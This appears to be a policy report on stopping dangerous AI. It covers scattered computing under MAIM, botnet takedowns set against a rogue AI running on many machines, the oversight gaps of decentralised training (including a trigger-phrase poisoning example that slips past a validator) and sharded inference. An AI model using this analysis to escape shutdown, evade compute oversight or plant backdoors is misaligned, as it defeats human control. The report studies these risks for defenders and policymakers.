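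| What the defender spreads | Assumption it weakens | What still helps the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training capacity over several giant sites | That targets are few | Satellites can find each site |
| Training over many small sites | That targets are few and visible | The sites need chips and fast links between them |
| Research over several laboratories | That a rival can see which project is dangerous | Each laboratory may still depend on a large site |
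| Copies of the weights over separate stores | That a finished model is hard to replace | Whoever restores a copy needs hardware to run it |

Because of such copies, a strike on a data centre may not shut an AI system down completely. MAIM aims only to delay a project, though, and the loss of computing capacity may be enough to do that.

The usual reply to the objection that computing could be scattered is that this has not yet happened at the scale that matters. Delaney notes that computing is still very centralised, and that spreading or hardening it would take time, during which a rival might catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues look to AI-assisted inspections for a later period, when advanced AI may need less computing or less centralisation. Arnold answers that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. The defender of MAIM in the comments also proposed that states could agree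 to keep their computing centralised so that each can still stop the other. States that did this would also give up the protection that scattering offers against fires, accidents and other enemies.

### Deterring attacks by surviving them

Researchers at RAND propose the opposite policy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry so resilient that an attack would achieve too little to be worth the risk. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a combination of resilience, mutual restraint and mutual assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

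Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a rival would take heavy protection as a sign that a state is preparing to race for dominance, and would strike while it still could. The rival's interpretation probably depends on what else it can see. Backup sites for hospitals and banks don't threaten a rival, but a secret, guarded complex for automated AI research might, even if both use the same engineering.

Delaney's policy suggestions follow the same division. For those who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests building AI sites in remote places and stopping short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can observe them and can use cyberattacks instead of missiles. For those who would rather have the United States race ahead, Delaney suggests hardening its data centres, investing in distributed training and promising severe retaliation. If the developers then lost control of their system, their own government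 would have to find and stop it on those hardened, scattered machines.

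## Botnet takedowns: what it has taken to stop software spread over many computers

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one person or group controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The controllers use it to steal passwords, install other criminals' software or flood a website with enough traffic to stop it working. Police forces and security companies have tried many times to shut botnets down. These takedowns are the best evidence available on how to stop software that runs on many machines when its controllers are trying to keep it running.

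Searching for infected machines one by one would work badly against a large botnet. Emotet, which police took over in January 2021, had infected about 1.6 million computers. Investigators with a 99% chance of finding and cleaning each one would still have missed about 16,000. Investigators have usually cut the connections between the hijacked machines, known as bots, and their controllers instead. The bots stay infected, but their controllers can't give them new work. This is containment, which means stopping a system from acting or spreading further without necessarily removing every copy. The method depends on how orders reach the bots.

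### Emotet: taking over the servers

Emotet reached computers through email attachments, and its operators charged other criminals to install software on them. The FBI agent Blair Newman (2021), in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, describes three tiers of servers behind Emotet. Every infected computer held a list of dozens of first-tier servers and tried them about every 15 minutes. Most of these were ordinary web servers that the operators had broken into. The first two tiers passed encrypted messages to the third, where the operators used control panels to send orders and updates.

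Anyone who controlled the upper tiers of Emotet's servers could update the bots. Police outside the United States gained access to some of those servers in their own countries and replaced the Emotet program there with their own file, which bots downloaded as a routine update. The file changed the encryption keys and replaced the list of servers with a list of police servers. The police servers recorded each bot's address so that someone could warn the owner, but they passed nothing on.

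Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that the Emotet botnet's infrastructure included several hundred servers. Authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took part in the takedown. Britain's National Crime Agency had worked with foreign colleagues for nearly two years to map the servers, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*. Hosting companies also had to help. The FBI told more than 20 of them in the United States that criminals had compromised addresses on their networks, and it alerted authorities in more than 50 other countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

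Getting the file onto the bots took longer than taking the servers. Over 45,000 of the infected computers appeared to be in the United States. Newman told the court that by 19 February, more than three weeks after the operation began, only about 2,000 American computers had received the police file. That is about 4%, though owners had probably cleaned or replaced some of the others. A computer could receive the file only if it was switched on and contacted the right server. The FBI had already obtained three warrants for this work and asked for a fourth, valid for two weeks. The file did not remove any ransomware or password-stealing software that Emotet had already installed.

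Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months after the takedown. It spread at first through computers infected with TrickBot, another botnet. In January 2021, the reporter Sean Lyngaas noted that TrickBot had survived attacks by Microsoft and US Cyber Command.

### GameOver Zeus: orders passed from machine to machine

GameOver Zeus appeared in September 2011 and stole banking passwords. The FBI estimated that it caused more than $100 million in losses. Security researchers estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, a quarter of them in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

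Gameover Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet, in which bots pass orders and updates directly to one another. Each bot kept a list of other infected machines and checked them for newer settings and programs. Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015), in *Gameover Zeus*, report that the operators issued new settings daily and a new program weekly. No single server had to deliver these, so police could not stop the updates by seizing one. The operators also controlled the network with a private cryptographic key, so police who took over an infected machine could not simply send orders in the operators' name, as police later did with Emotet.

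The defenders had to cut three kinds of connection, and they began with the peer lists. Bots regularly sent one another up to ten addresses of other bots, and the defenders used this exchange to fill the lists with addresses of their own machines, called sinkholes. A bot with only sinkholes on its list could no longer receive updates from real peers.

Stolen data and some commands took a different route, through selected bots that acted as relays to the operators' servers. Each bot kept a list of up to 20 relays, and the defenders could put false ones on it. But a bot switched to a new relay only when its current one became unreachable, so the defenders needed internet service providers to help force the switch.

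The last connection was a backup for bots that had lost all their peers. These bots used a formula to calculate a series of domain names and looked there for new instructions. The defenders worked out the formula, calculated the names in advance and pointed them to a server that handed out a list of sinkholes. They needed help from the registries, which manage endings such as .com and .org. Some registries helped voluntarily, while others required a court order.

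Some of the domain names ended in .ru, Russia's country domain. The American court first ordered internet service providers to block these names. The government also asked ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, to help arrange a block. The court dropped its requirement after the government reported that a block was already in place (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, *Second Amended Preliminary Injunction*, 2014).

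All of this had to be closely coordinated, according to the security company CrowdStrike, to prevent the operators from regaining control through whichever channel remained. The defenders also had to take the operators' own servers offline, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2014) said that the criminals had set up infrastructure in half a dozen countries. Police from twelve countries took part. Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike gave technical help, and Microsoft, Symantec and others helped victims remove the software.

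The Justice Department did not say in its announcement how long the preparation took, but the wider investigation was at least a year and a half old. In September 2012, prosecutors had charged Evgeniy Bogachev, the Russian they accused of running the botnet, under one of his online names.

The operation cut off almost every bot, but cleaning the infected computers took much longer. In July 2014, all or nearly all the active infected computers were communicating only with the government's substitute server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. CRN's *DOJ* reported that the number of infected computers fell 31%, from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July. Figures for the size of a botnet are rough, and these counts are far below the earlier estimates.

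The old network was still out of action that month, but security researchers reported that the same group had begun to distribute new malware. Bogachev was not in custody. The blocks also had to be updated, because the formula could produce new domain names. In August 2015, almost 15 months after its first order, the court was still instructing registries how to handle lists of names (*Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction*, 2015).

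### Two takedowns in 2026

The largest recent operation took place on 19 March 2026, when American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices (U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026)). KimWolf alone had taken over more than two million Android devices, mainly off-brand smart TVs and set-top boxes, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026). The four botnets also included video recorders, webcams and home routers. The operators sold access to the devices for attacks that flooded targets with up to about 30 terabits of traffic per second, a record.

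American investigators seized domain names and virtual servers that the controllers used, while Canada and Germany targeted the controllers themselves. More than a dozen companies helped, including Amazon, Google and Cloudflare. The Justice Department cautiously described the aim as "limiting or eliminating" the botnets' ability to attack, and The Hacker News noted that nobody had announced any arrests. The operation shows that controllers still use infrastructure that a court can order seized, even for botnets of this size.

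Sality, a much smaller botnet, is the better recent test of peer-to-peer control. On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike and police from the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania cut its operator off from more than 15,000 machines, according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026). CircleID points out that the figure of one million machines in news reports describes the botnet's historical reach.

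The defenders again used the peer lists. Every 40 minutes, each Sality bot checked whether the peers on its list were still online. CrowdStrike exploited these checks to make bots discard the real peers' addresses and keep those of sinkholes, which are servers controlled by the defenders. Most of the infected machines were behind firewalls and nobody could contact them from outside, so the defenders waited for them to connect on their own. Meanwhile, police seized the domain names from which bots could have fetched new malware.

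In a post quoted by CyberScoop, CrowdStrike wrote that the properties that made Sality resilient had also made the takedown possible. Bots that find one another by exchanging addresses can receive false addresses in the same way. Peer-to-peer control had removed the central server as a target, but the bots all depended on the address list that replaced it.

Sality nevertheless ran for 23 years, and Europol, the EU's police agency, had supported work against it since 2017, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Its design is probably only part of the reason it lasted so long. CrowdStrike estimates that the operator made at least $150,000 from Sality's main program of recent years, far less than the losses from GameOver Zeus, so police may have had more urgent cases.

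Domain names remain a common weakness. In early September 2026 the US government announced that it had disrupted QScan and QTRouter, two Chinese espionage systems. According to Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, their makers had written fixed domain names into both, and these domains could be seized by court order. Uren does not expect China to give up such networks, because they are too useful.

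Seizing a criminal botnet's servers or poisoning its peer lists stops that network, but anyone who still has the software and the skill can build another. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told Lyngaas that success often depends on arresting the main people and keeping them in custody, as well as seizing their equipment. Ukrainian police raided suspects in the Emotet case, and the research company Intel 471 reported several arrests, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Prolific Botnet Is Disrupted by Six-Nation Enforcement Team*. Emotet still returned within the year.

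### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a MIRI paper, treats a rogue AI confined to a few data centres as the optimistic case. In its pessimistic case, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet, and tracing them all might be impossible.

The size of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, makes them easier to defend against than bots. A bot is a small program that can run on a webcam, and the owner may never notice it. Every copy of a frontier model needs costly accelerators and draws a noticeable amount of power. None of the set-top boxes, routers or video recorders in the March 2026 botnets could have run one. A rogue frontier model could therefore run on far fewer machines, many of which belong to companies that monitor their hardware and pay for its electricity.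 This advantage shrinks as smaller models become more capable, since some already run on personal computers.

Cutting software off from its controller worked in all these cases, but it may do much less against an AI. The effect depends on what the software needs from outside. Cryptolocker, a ransomware program that GameOver Zeus helped to spread, could not encrypt the files on a newly infected computer without contacting its operators' servers. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that Cryptolocker was effectively useless once police had cut that connection. When a user copied a cryptocurrency wallet address, Sality's main program replaced it with one of the operator's. A program like this needs no new orders for each theft, so it may keep working on a machine that defenders have isolated.

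An AI that runs on one server and only directs small programs elsewhere would resemble Cryptolocker, and seizing that server would stop most of the activity. But a complete copy of a capable model, running on its own machine, could choose its next step without outside instructions. Separating it from other copies would prevent coordination but would not stop it from running. To stop it, defenders would have to cut the machine's whole internet connection or turn the machine off. That would depend on the slowest part of a botnet takedown, in which internet providers and owners deal with machines individually. With GameOver Zeus, that work reduced infections by less than a third in a month.

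Botnets also behave predictably. Emotet bots contacted their servers every 15 minutes, Sality bots checked their peers every 40, and GameOver Zeus generated its backup domain names with a formula that defenders could run too. An AI that could rewrite its own programs might notice a false peer list and change its methods on every machine without a human directing it. None of these botnets did that, so they provide no evidence about how well defenders would cope with such an AI.

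Such changes would also create a problem for the AI, because copies that each changed their own methods could lose contact with one another. Sality's operator, for example, ran two versions of the botnet with incompatible protocols and different encryption keys, and the two formed separate networks. Copies of an AI could agree on the changes first, but they would need a channel for doing so, and defenders could look for it.

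If an AI has no human controller, police also have nobody to arrest. They could still put pressure on the people and companies whose services it needs, such as those that rent out computers or handle payments. The FBI's warnings to hosting companies in the Emotet case are a precedent, although most of those companies were hosting the malware unknowingly and had good reason to cooperate.

The need to prepare across borders is the lesson that applies most directly to AI. All these operations relied on foreign police and private companies, and the American authorities also needed court orders, some of which they had to renew repeatedly. Investigators could spend years preparing because the damage in the meantime, though serious, was limited. Governments facing a dangerous AI might not have that long, so they would need to settle in advance who may redirect a domain name, disconnect a customer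 or enter a data centre, and how to ask another country to do the same.

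## Training one model on machines with many owners

A botnet can run on webcams and routers because each machine does a small job independently. Training a large AI model is harder to spread out because the machines all update the same weights and must share their changes with each other. For years, this kept training inside data centres. Since 2023, researchers have made it practical to train one large language model over the ordinary internet, using machines in many places and often with different owners. They call this decentralised training. It could weaken rules that rely on finding large data centres, and some projects accept unvetted contributors.

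### Why training usually happens in one place

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers in its weights, over many thousands of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, measure how badly the model predicted it, and calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The list of these changes is called the gradient, and it has one entry per parameter. When many chips share the work, each processes part of the batch, and they must combine their gradients before the next step.

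Data centres have special networks for training one model on many machines. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), links inside one machine carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, and links between machines carry tens. An internet connection carries hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousand times less than the links between machines in a data centre. Signals also take tens to hundreds of milliseconds over the internet, compared with a few microseconds in a data centre.

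A training step can't finish until every chip has sent its results, so one slow or broken chip delays all the others. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Staff in a data centre can replace the faulty part and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. But if volunteers supply the machines and one leaves every few minutes, a run that restarted each time would hardly progress.

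Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years by the usual method.

### DiLoCo, step by step

Most of the recent projects build on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed that groups of chips should work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Each group, called a worker, has a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training text. One round goes as follows:

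1. All k workers start with the same weights, θ(t−1).
2. Each worker trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others, and ends with its own weights, θᵢ(t).
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. This difference records the combined effect of all its steps.
4. The workers average their differences:

   Δ(t) = (1/k) × Σᵢ (θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t))

5. An "outer" update uses this average to change the shared weights. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum. Every worker then receives the new weights and starts the next round.

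The workers communicate once every H steps instead of after each one, so H = 500 means 500 times less communication.

At two bytes per parameter, the gradient of a model with ten billion parameters is 20 GB, which takes 160 seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s. If each step needs 40 seconds of computing and the machines send the gradient after every step, they spend 160 of every 200 seconds, or 80% of their time, on communication. If they instead send the change in their parameters once per 100 steps, at one byte per parameter, they spend 80 seconds on communication after 4,000 seconds of computing, or about 2% of their time. The usual procedure for averaging moves roughly twice as much data over each connection, which would raise that share to about 4%.

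Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on small models, with 60 to 400 million parameters. They measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. In the main test, with eight workers communicating every 500 steps, DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computing. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

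More workers make the method less efficient. Drawing on later experiments, Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight lowers the model's quality as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in workers has the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to train an equally good model.

### The main runs

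The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo in autumn 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. The run took 42 days. Thirty contributors together provided up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, in five countries on three continents (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*).

The settings were close to those in the example, with 100 steps between exchanges and one byte per parameter. The 100 steps took about 38 minutes. An exchange typically took 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were on three continents, so the machines spent 96% of their time computing in the first case and 83% in the second. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which were also trained on a trillion tokens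 but in data centres, scored 35.1% and 46.9%.

Prime Intellect's next project, INTELLECT-2, distributed a different kind of training: reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. Contributors' machines generated the attempts while a trusted cluster updated the weights, so contributors didn't need to exchange gradients (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). They downloaded 62 GB of new weights in about 14 minutes, and the cluster could still learn from attempts made with slightly outdated weights. Epoch AI puts the number of machines at more than 800.

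INTELLECT-2 gained little from the training. The training started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and raised its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 76.6 to 78.8, but lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement.

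A high parameter count does not guarantee quality. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the company's Consilience run, with 40 billion parameters, as the largest distributed training run up to then. But *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of the model from that run scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%. Other researchers used a method called DiLoCoX to train a model with 107 billion parameters on 20 machines. They did not disclose how much text it processed, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, considers it a test of the technique rather than a full training run.

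Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues describe, was the largest decentralised training run completed by March 2026. The company Covenant AI trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 in each round.

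Covenant AI compressed the differences much further than Prime Intellect had. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, along with their positions, and used two bits for each value. It saved the remaining values to add to later rounds. This made each message more than 146 times smaller. Participants computed for 20 minutes per round, and Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds on average, so the machines were computing 94.5% of the time.

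That percentage looks too high for the connection speeds in the same paper. Each message would be about 2 GB after compression, so downloading the messages from 16 other participants at the stated limit of 500 Mbit/s would take more than eight minutes. The real connections were probably faster than this limit, and the machines would have waited longer on slower ones.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, below Llama 2's 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B performs about as well as a model roughly three years older, and much worse than the best models of 2026.

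In July 2026 Pluralis Research reported a smaller run on much more ordinary hardware. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Most of the 330 contributing machines had consumer GPUs, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Pluralis divided the model into seven stages and had several machines hold each stage, rather than giving each machine a complete copy. The machines passed compressed intermediate results between stages over the internet. For the same theoretical computing power, they processed 63% as many tokens as H100 chips in a data centre, and the training error ended slightly higher than in a centralised run.

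### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of what it estimated for the largest models of the time, such as Grok 4. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token. By that rule Covenant-72B needed

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations,

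which is within the same range, so its completion did not close the gap.

The compute used in decentralised training runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years (log 1000 / log 4). Epoch AI's estimate is five and a half years.

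Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long, mainly because the projects would have to attract so much hardware. One precedent it considers is Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers. At its peak, Folding@home could have supported a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's. Another is Bitcoin, whose equipment cost about $30 billion, enough to build an AI site of roughly a gigawatt. Epoch AI concludes from such comparisons that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are unlikely to catch up this decade.

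Experts disagree about whether the internet would be fast enough for frontier-scale training. Epoch AI thinks that combining known ways of saving bandwidth would probably make it feasible, with some loss of quality. An expert quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* thinks that a network of ordinary computers is almost hopeless for frontier models but that several small data centres might work. The 2026 runs fit either view. Covenant-72B's participants had data-centre chips, while Pluralis used consumer GPUs to train a model about an eighth of the size.

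BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a company blog post, describes a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that Covenant AI had used. With 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline, training would need about 250 times as much computing as Covenant-72B. A design that uses only part of the model for each token would need less.

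The largest companies have little reason to train over the public internet, because they can afford data centres, which are more efficient. Some still study the same methods, partly to cope with hardware failures and reuse older chips. Google's researchers followed DiLoCo with *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

### False and poisoned updates

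A company that trains a model in its own data centre can usually trust its machines to do the work it gives them. That trust isn't safe in an open run, where a contributor may copy someone else's update, send random numbers to collect a payment, or poison the model with updates that teach it something harmful. Software that copes with machines breaking down may not cope with machines that send wrong results on purpose. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that Learning@home, an early system for decentralised training, handled failures but not hostile participants.

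INTELLECT-1 avoided much of the problem by accepting only approved contributors. Covenant-72B relied on a filter called Gauntlet, in which a program called the validator added a contributor's update to the model and measured whether the model then predicted small samples of text better. To save time, the validator tested only some of the updates each round and kept a running ranking of contributors. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that contributor with the improvement on other text. If the update helped more with the other text, the contributor had probably copied it or skipped the assigned work, and received a negative score. The system also scaled the updates to a typical size so that nobody could dominate the average by sending enormous numbers.

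An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and Gauntlet selected updates from 16.9 of them. These figures don't measure how many attacks Gauntlet stopped, because it could select at most 20 updates per round, some rejected updates were just late or faulty, and nobody knows how many accepted updates were harmful.

Gauntlet's main test is better at catching laziness than sabotage. Suppose a contributor trains on the assigned text but adds examples that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The update could still improve the model's predictions on ordinary text, and the validator's samples probably wouldn't contain the phrase. With 17 equally weighted updates, one contributor supplies about 6% of each round's change and can try again every round. Good benchmark scores wouldn't rule out the hidden behaviour either, because ordinary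 tests don't contain the phrase.

Contributors to INTELLECT-2 sent worked answers instead of updates, and these were easier to check. Each answer came with a compact record of the model's internal calculations. A trusted validator could repeat the calculations up to 100 times faster than the contributor had generated the answer, and so detect altered weights. Validators only had to check a random sample, since contributors didn't know which answers would be examined. A formula assigned the questions so that contributors couldn't pick easy ones. Other checks looked for answers that had been cut short or written with a smaller model. Contributors who failed lost their stake and their place in the run.

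These checks leave gaps too. Contributors' machines reported the marks for their own answers, and one check only required the marks to fall within a permitted range, so a false mark in that range would pass it even if the answer was wrong. Contributors also took a risk, because their machines ran code that the model had written. Prime Intellect isolated this code from the rest of the machine, but Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that more complex tasks would need stronger isolation.

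Pluralis used a program called the Authorizer to check each new machine's software before letting the machine join. In experiments with a smaller model, training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and recovered fully once the failing machines were removed. The experiments didn't test what happens when a machine takes part but sends a carefully chosen wrong answer.

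### Who could have stopped these runs

All of these projects kept some parts central, often for security. Prime Intellect sent INTELLECT-2's weights to contributors through its own trusted relay servers, because contributors who passed the weights directly to one another would have seen one another's network addresses and could have attacked them. Jaghouar and colleagues name two other components, one that found machines and one that gave them tasks, as potential single points of failure, and plan to replace them with a peer-to-peer design.

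Covenant-72B also depended on outside companies. Participants uploaded their updates to Cloudflare storage, and everyone else downloaded them from there. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency, handled coordination and rewards. According to Templar Research's *checkpoint one*, the validator with the largest stake of this currency stored the checkpoints that participants who joined late needed.

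The table's last column is an inference from how each system worked.

| Run | What stayed central | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | List of active machines, private network, choice of contributors, core code | Prime Intellect; the network provider Tailscale could have interrupted it |
| INTELLECT-2 | Training cluster, validators, coordination, relay servers | Prime Intellect, or whoever hosted its cluster |
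| Consilience | Screening of contributors on the test network, core team | Probably Nous Research |
| Covenant-72B | Validator, Cloudflare storage, Bittensor payments, core code | Covenant AI; Cloudflare could have interrupted it |
| Pluralis-8B | Authorizer, checkpoint storage, monitoring, core code | Pluralis Research |

Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* presented central screening as a temporary measure, with open participation to follow.

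On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. He accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network despite its claims to be decentralised, and of suspending payments to Covenant AI's projects, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold some of his holdings, which affected payments as any investor's sale would. *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (The Block, 2026) notes that he did not answer the claim that he controlled the three-person group that approves network upgrades. If Dare is right, one more person might have been able to stop Covenant-72B while it was training. A loss of payments could have been enough, since many contributors would probably have left.

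Stopping the organisers would not have erased the models. Under DiLoCo every worker has a complete copy, and newcomers to INTELLECT-1 downloaded theirs from another participant. Contributors with the skill and enough hardware could therefore have regrouped and continued without Prime Intellect. The project did restart from a checkpoint once, after losing four of its twelve machines at the same time. Fully shutting down such a run would require every contributor to delete or surrender their copy.

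Pluralis-8B's design makes this easier to prevent, because no contributor has the whole model. Training would stop if all the machines holding any one of the seven stages disappeared. The other contributors could not rebuild that stage from their own pieces and would need the checkpoints, which Pluralis stored.

### Rules that look for large clusters

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume training happens in large clusters, which are easy to detect and belong to few organisations. Spreading training out weakens this assumption, but how much depends on who does it.

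A single company may split a training run among its own data centres because no one place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes sites near existing power stations, each with a few hundred megawatts to spare. Governments could track these sites because they are still large and dedicated fibre-optic cables join them. A rule that counted all the computing a company used for one model would cover such a run, although a limit on each building would miss it.

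Training over the internet doesn't require a large building that someone could find. If each of Covenant-72B's 20 participants at a time had the minimum of eight chips, the run used about 160 chips, with far too few in any one place to show up in a satellite image. Scher and others have proposed an international ban on training with more than 10²⁴ operations. Covenant-72B used about half that, so the same network could have passed the limit by running a little more than twice as long.

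A rule could also miscount by leaving out contributors' machines. In training INTELLECT-2, contributors did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster, so an inspector who counted only the cluster would have seen less than a fifth of the total.

Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects set a lower limit on the size of models that governments can control by watching data centres. Governments might still be able to regulate the largest models this way, but they could not count on preventing a model small enough for a decentralised network to train. Better chips and algorithms will let the same number of machines produce more capable models, so this limit will matter more over time.

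For now, these projects are easy to find because they recruit strangers, publish their progress and often record contributions on a public blockchain. An investigator could join an open run like anyone else. Governments could also give orders to the companies that run the central parts. A secret run could not recruit openly, so its organizers would have to find enough hardware among people who trust one another.

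A public run with no organiser would be harder for a government to control. After Covenant AI left, Steeves predicted that the dispute would lead to Bittensor projects that "run headless". If one succeeded, a government could still try to block its storage and payments, but otherwise it might have to approach the machines' owners one by one.

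## Running one model in pieces on many machines

Running a trained model takes far less computing than training it, but the weights still have to fit into memory. The largest open models are too big for one graphics card, so some volunteers divide a model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, among computers connected over the ordinary internet. This method, called sharding, lets people without a data centre run a very large model, though slowly, and the model stops if any piece goes missing.

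### A trillion parameters on gaming cards

Suppose volunteers want to run a model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits (half a byte) each. The weights take 500 GB. A large gaming card has 24 GB of memory, so the volunteers need at least 21 cards, each in a different home. That leaves 4 GB across all the cards for the intermediate results of users' conversations, so a real system would need a few more cards.

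Every token has to pass through all the layers in order, and so through all 21 machines. If each hop takes 50 ms, including the last one back to the user, a token spends 21 × 50 ms, or about a second, in transit. The machines can't start on the reply's next token until this one is finished, because each token depends on the one before, as *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) explains. A 500-token reply would take almost nine minutes.

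Home computers also go offline. If each machine is up 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 21 are up together only 0.95²¹ = 34% of the time. Spare copies of each piece help enormously. With three machines per piece, a piece is missing only when all three are down, so the model is available

(1 − 0.05³)²¹ = 99.7% of the time.

This takes 63 machines, and any holder of one piece must be able to connect to any holder of the next. If the same 63 machines formed three fixed chains, at least one chain would be complete only 71% of the time.

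### How Petals passed a request along

Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, built a system of this kind for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. A user's request takes the following path:

1. The user's computer looks up which servers hold which layers and picks a fast chain that covers the whole model.
2. It converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors to the first server.
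3. Each server runs its layers and passes the result on. It keeps its intermediate results, so that for later tokens it only has to process the newest one.
4. The user's computer receives the last server's output, chooses the next token and sends that through the chain.

The machines send each other small messages, so delay matters much more than bandwidth. In a second paper, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) calculate that one token takes up 24 KiB in a model the size of GPT-3. Llama 2 70B, split over three graphics cards, produced 2.29 tokens per second when a round trip took under 5 ms and 1.57 when it took 100 ms.

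BLOOM ran at 0.83 tokens per second on 14 personal and university servers in Europe and North America, compared with 2.46 on three data-centre cards in a single machine. If each token passed through all 14 servers, it took about 86 ms per server, including computing time, so the 50 ms per hop in the trillion-parameter example may be optimistic. Petals' documentation gives a top speed of 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B.

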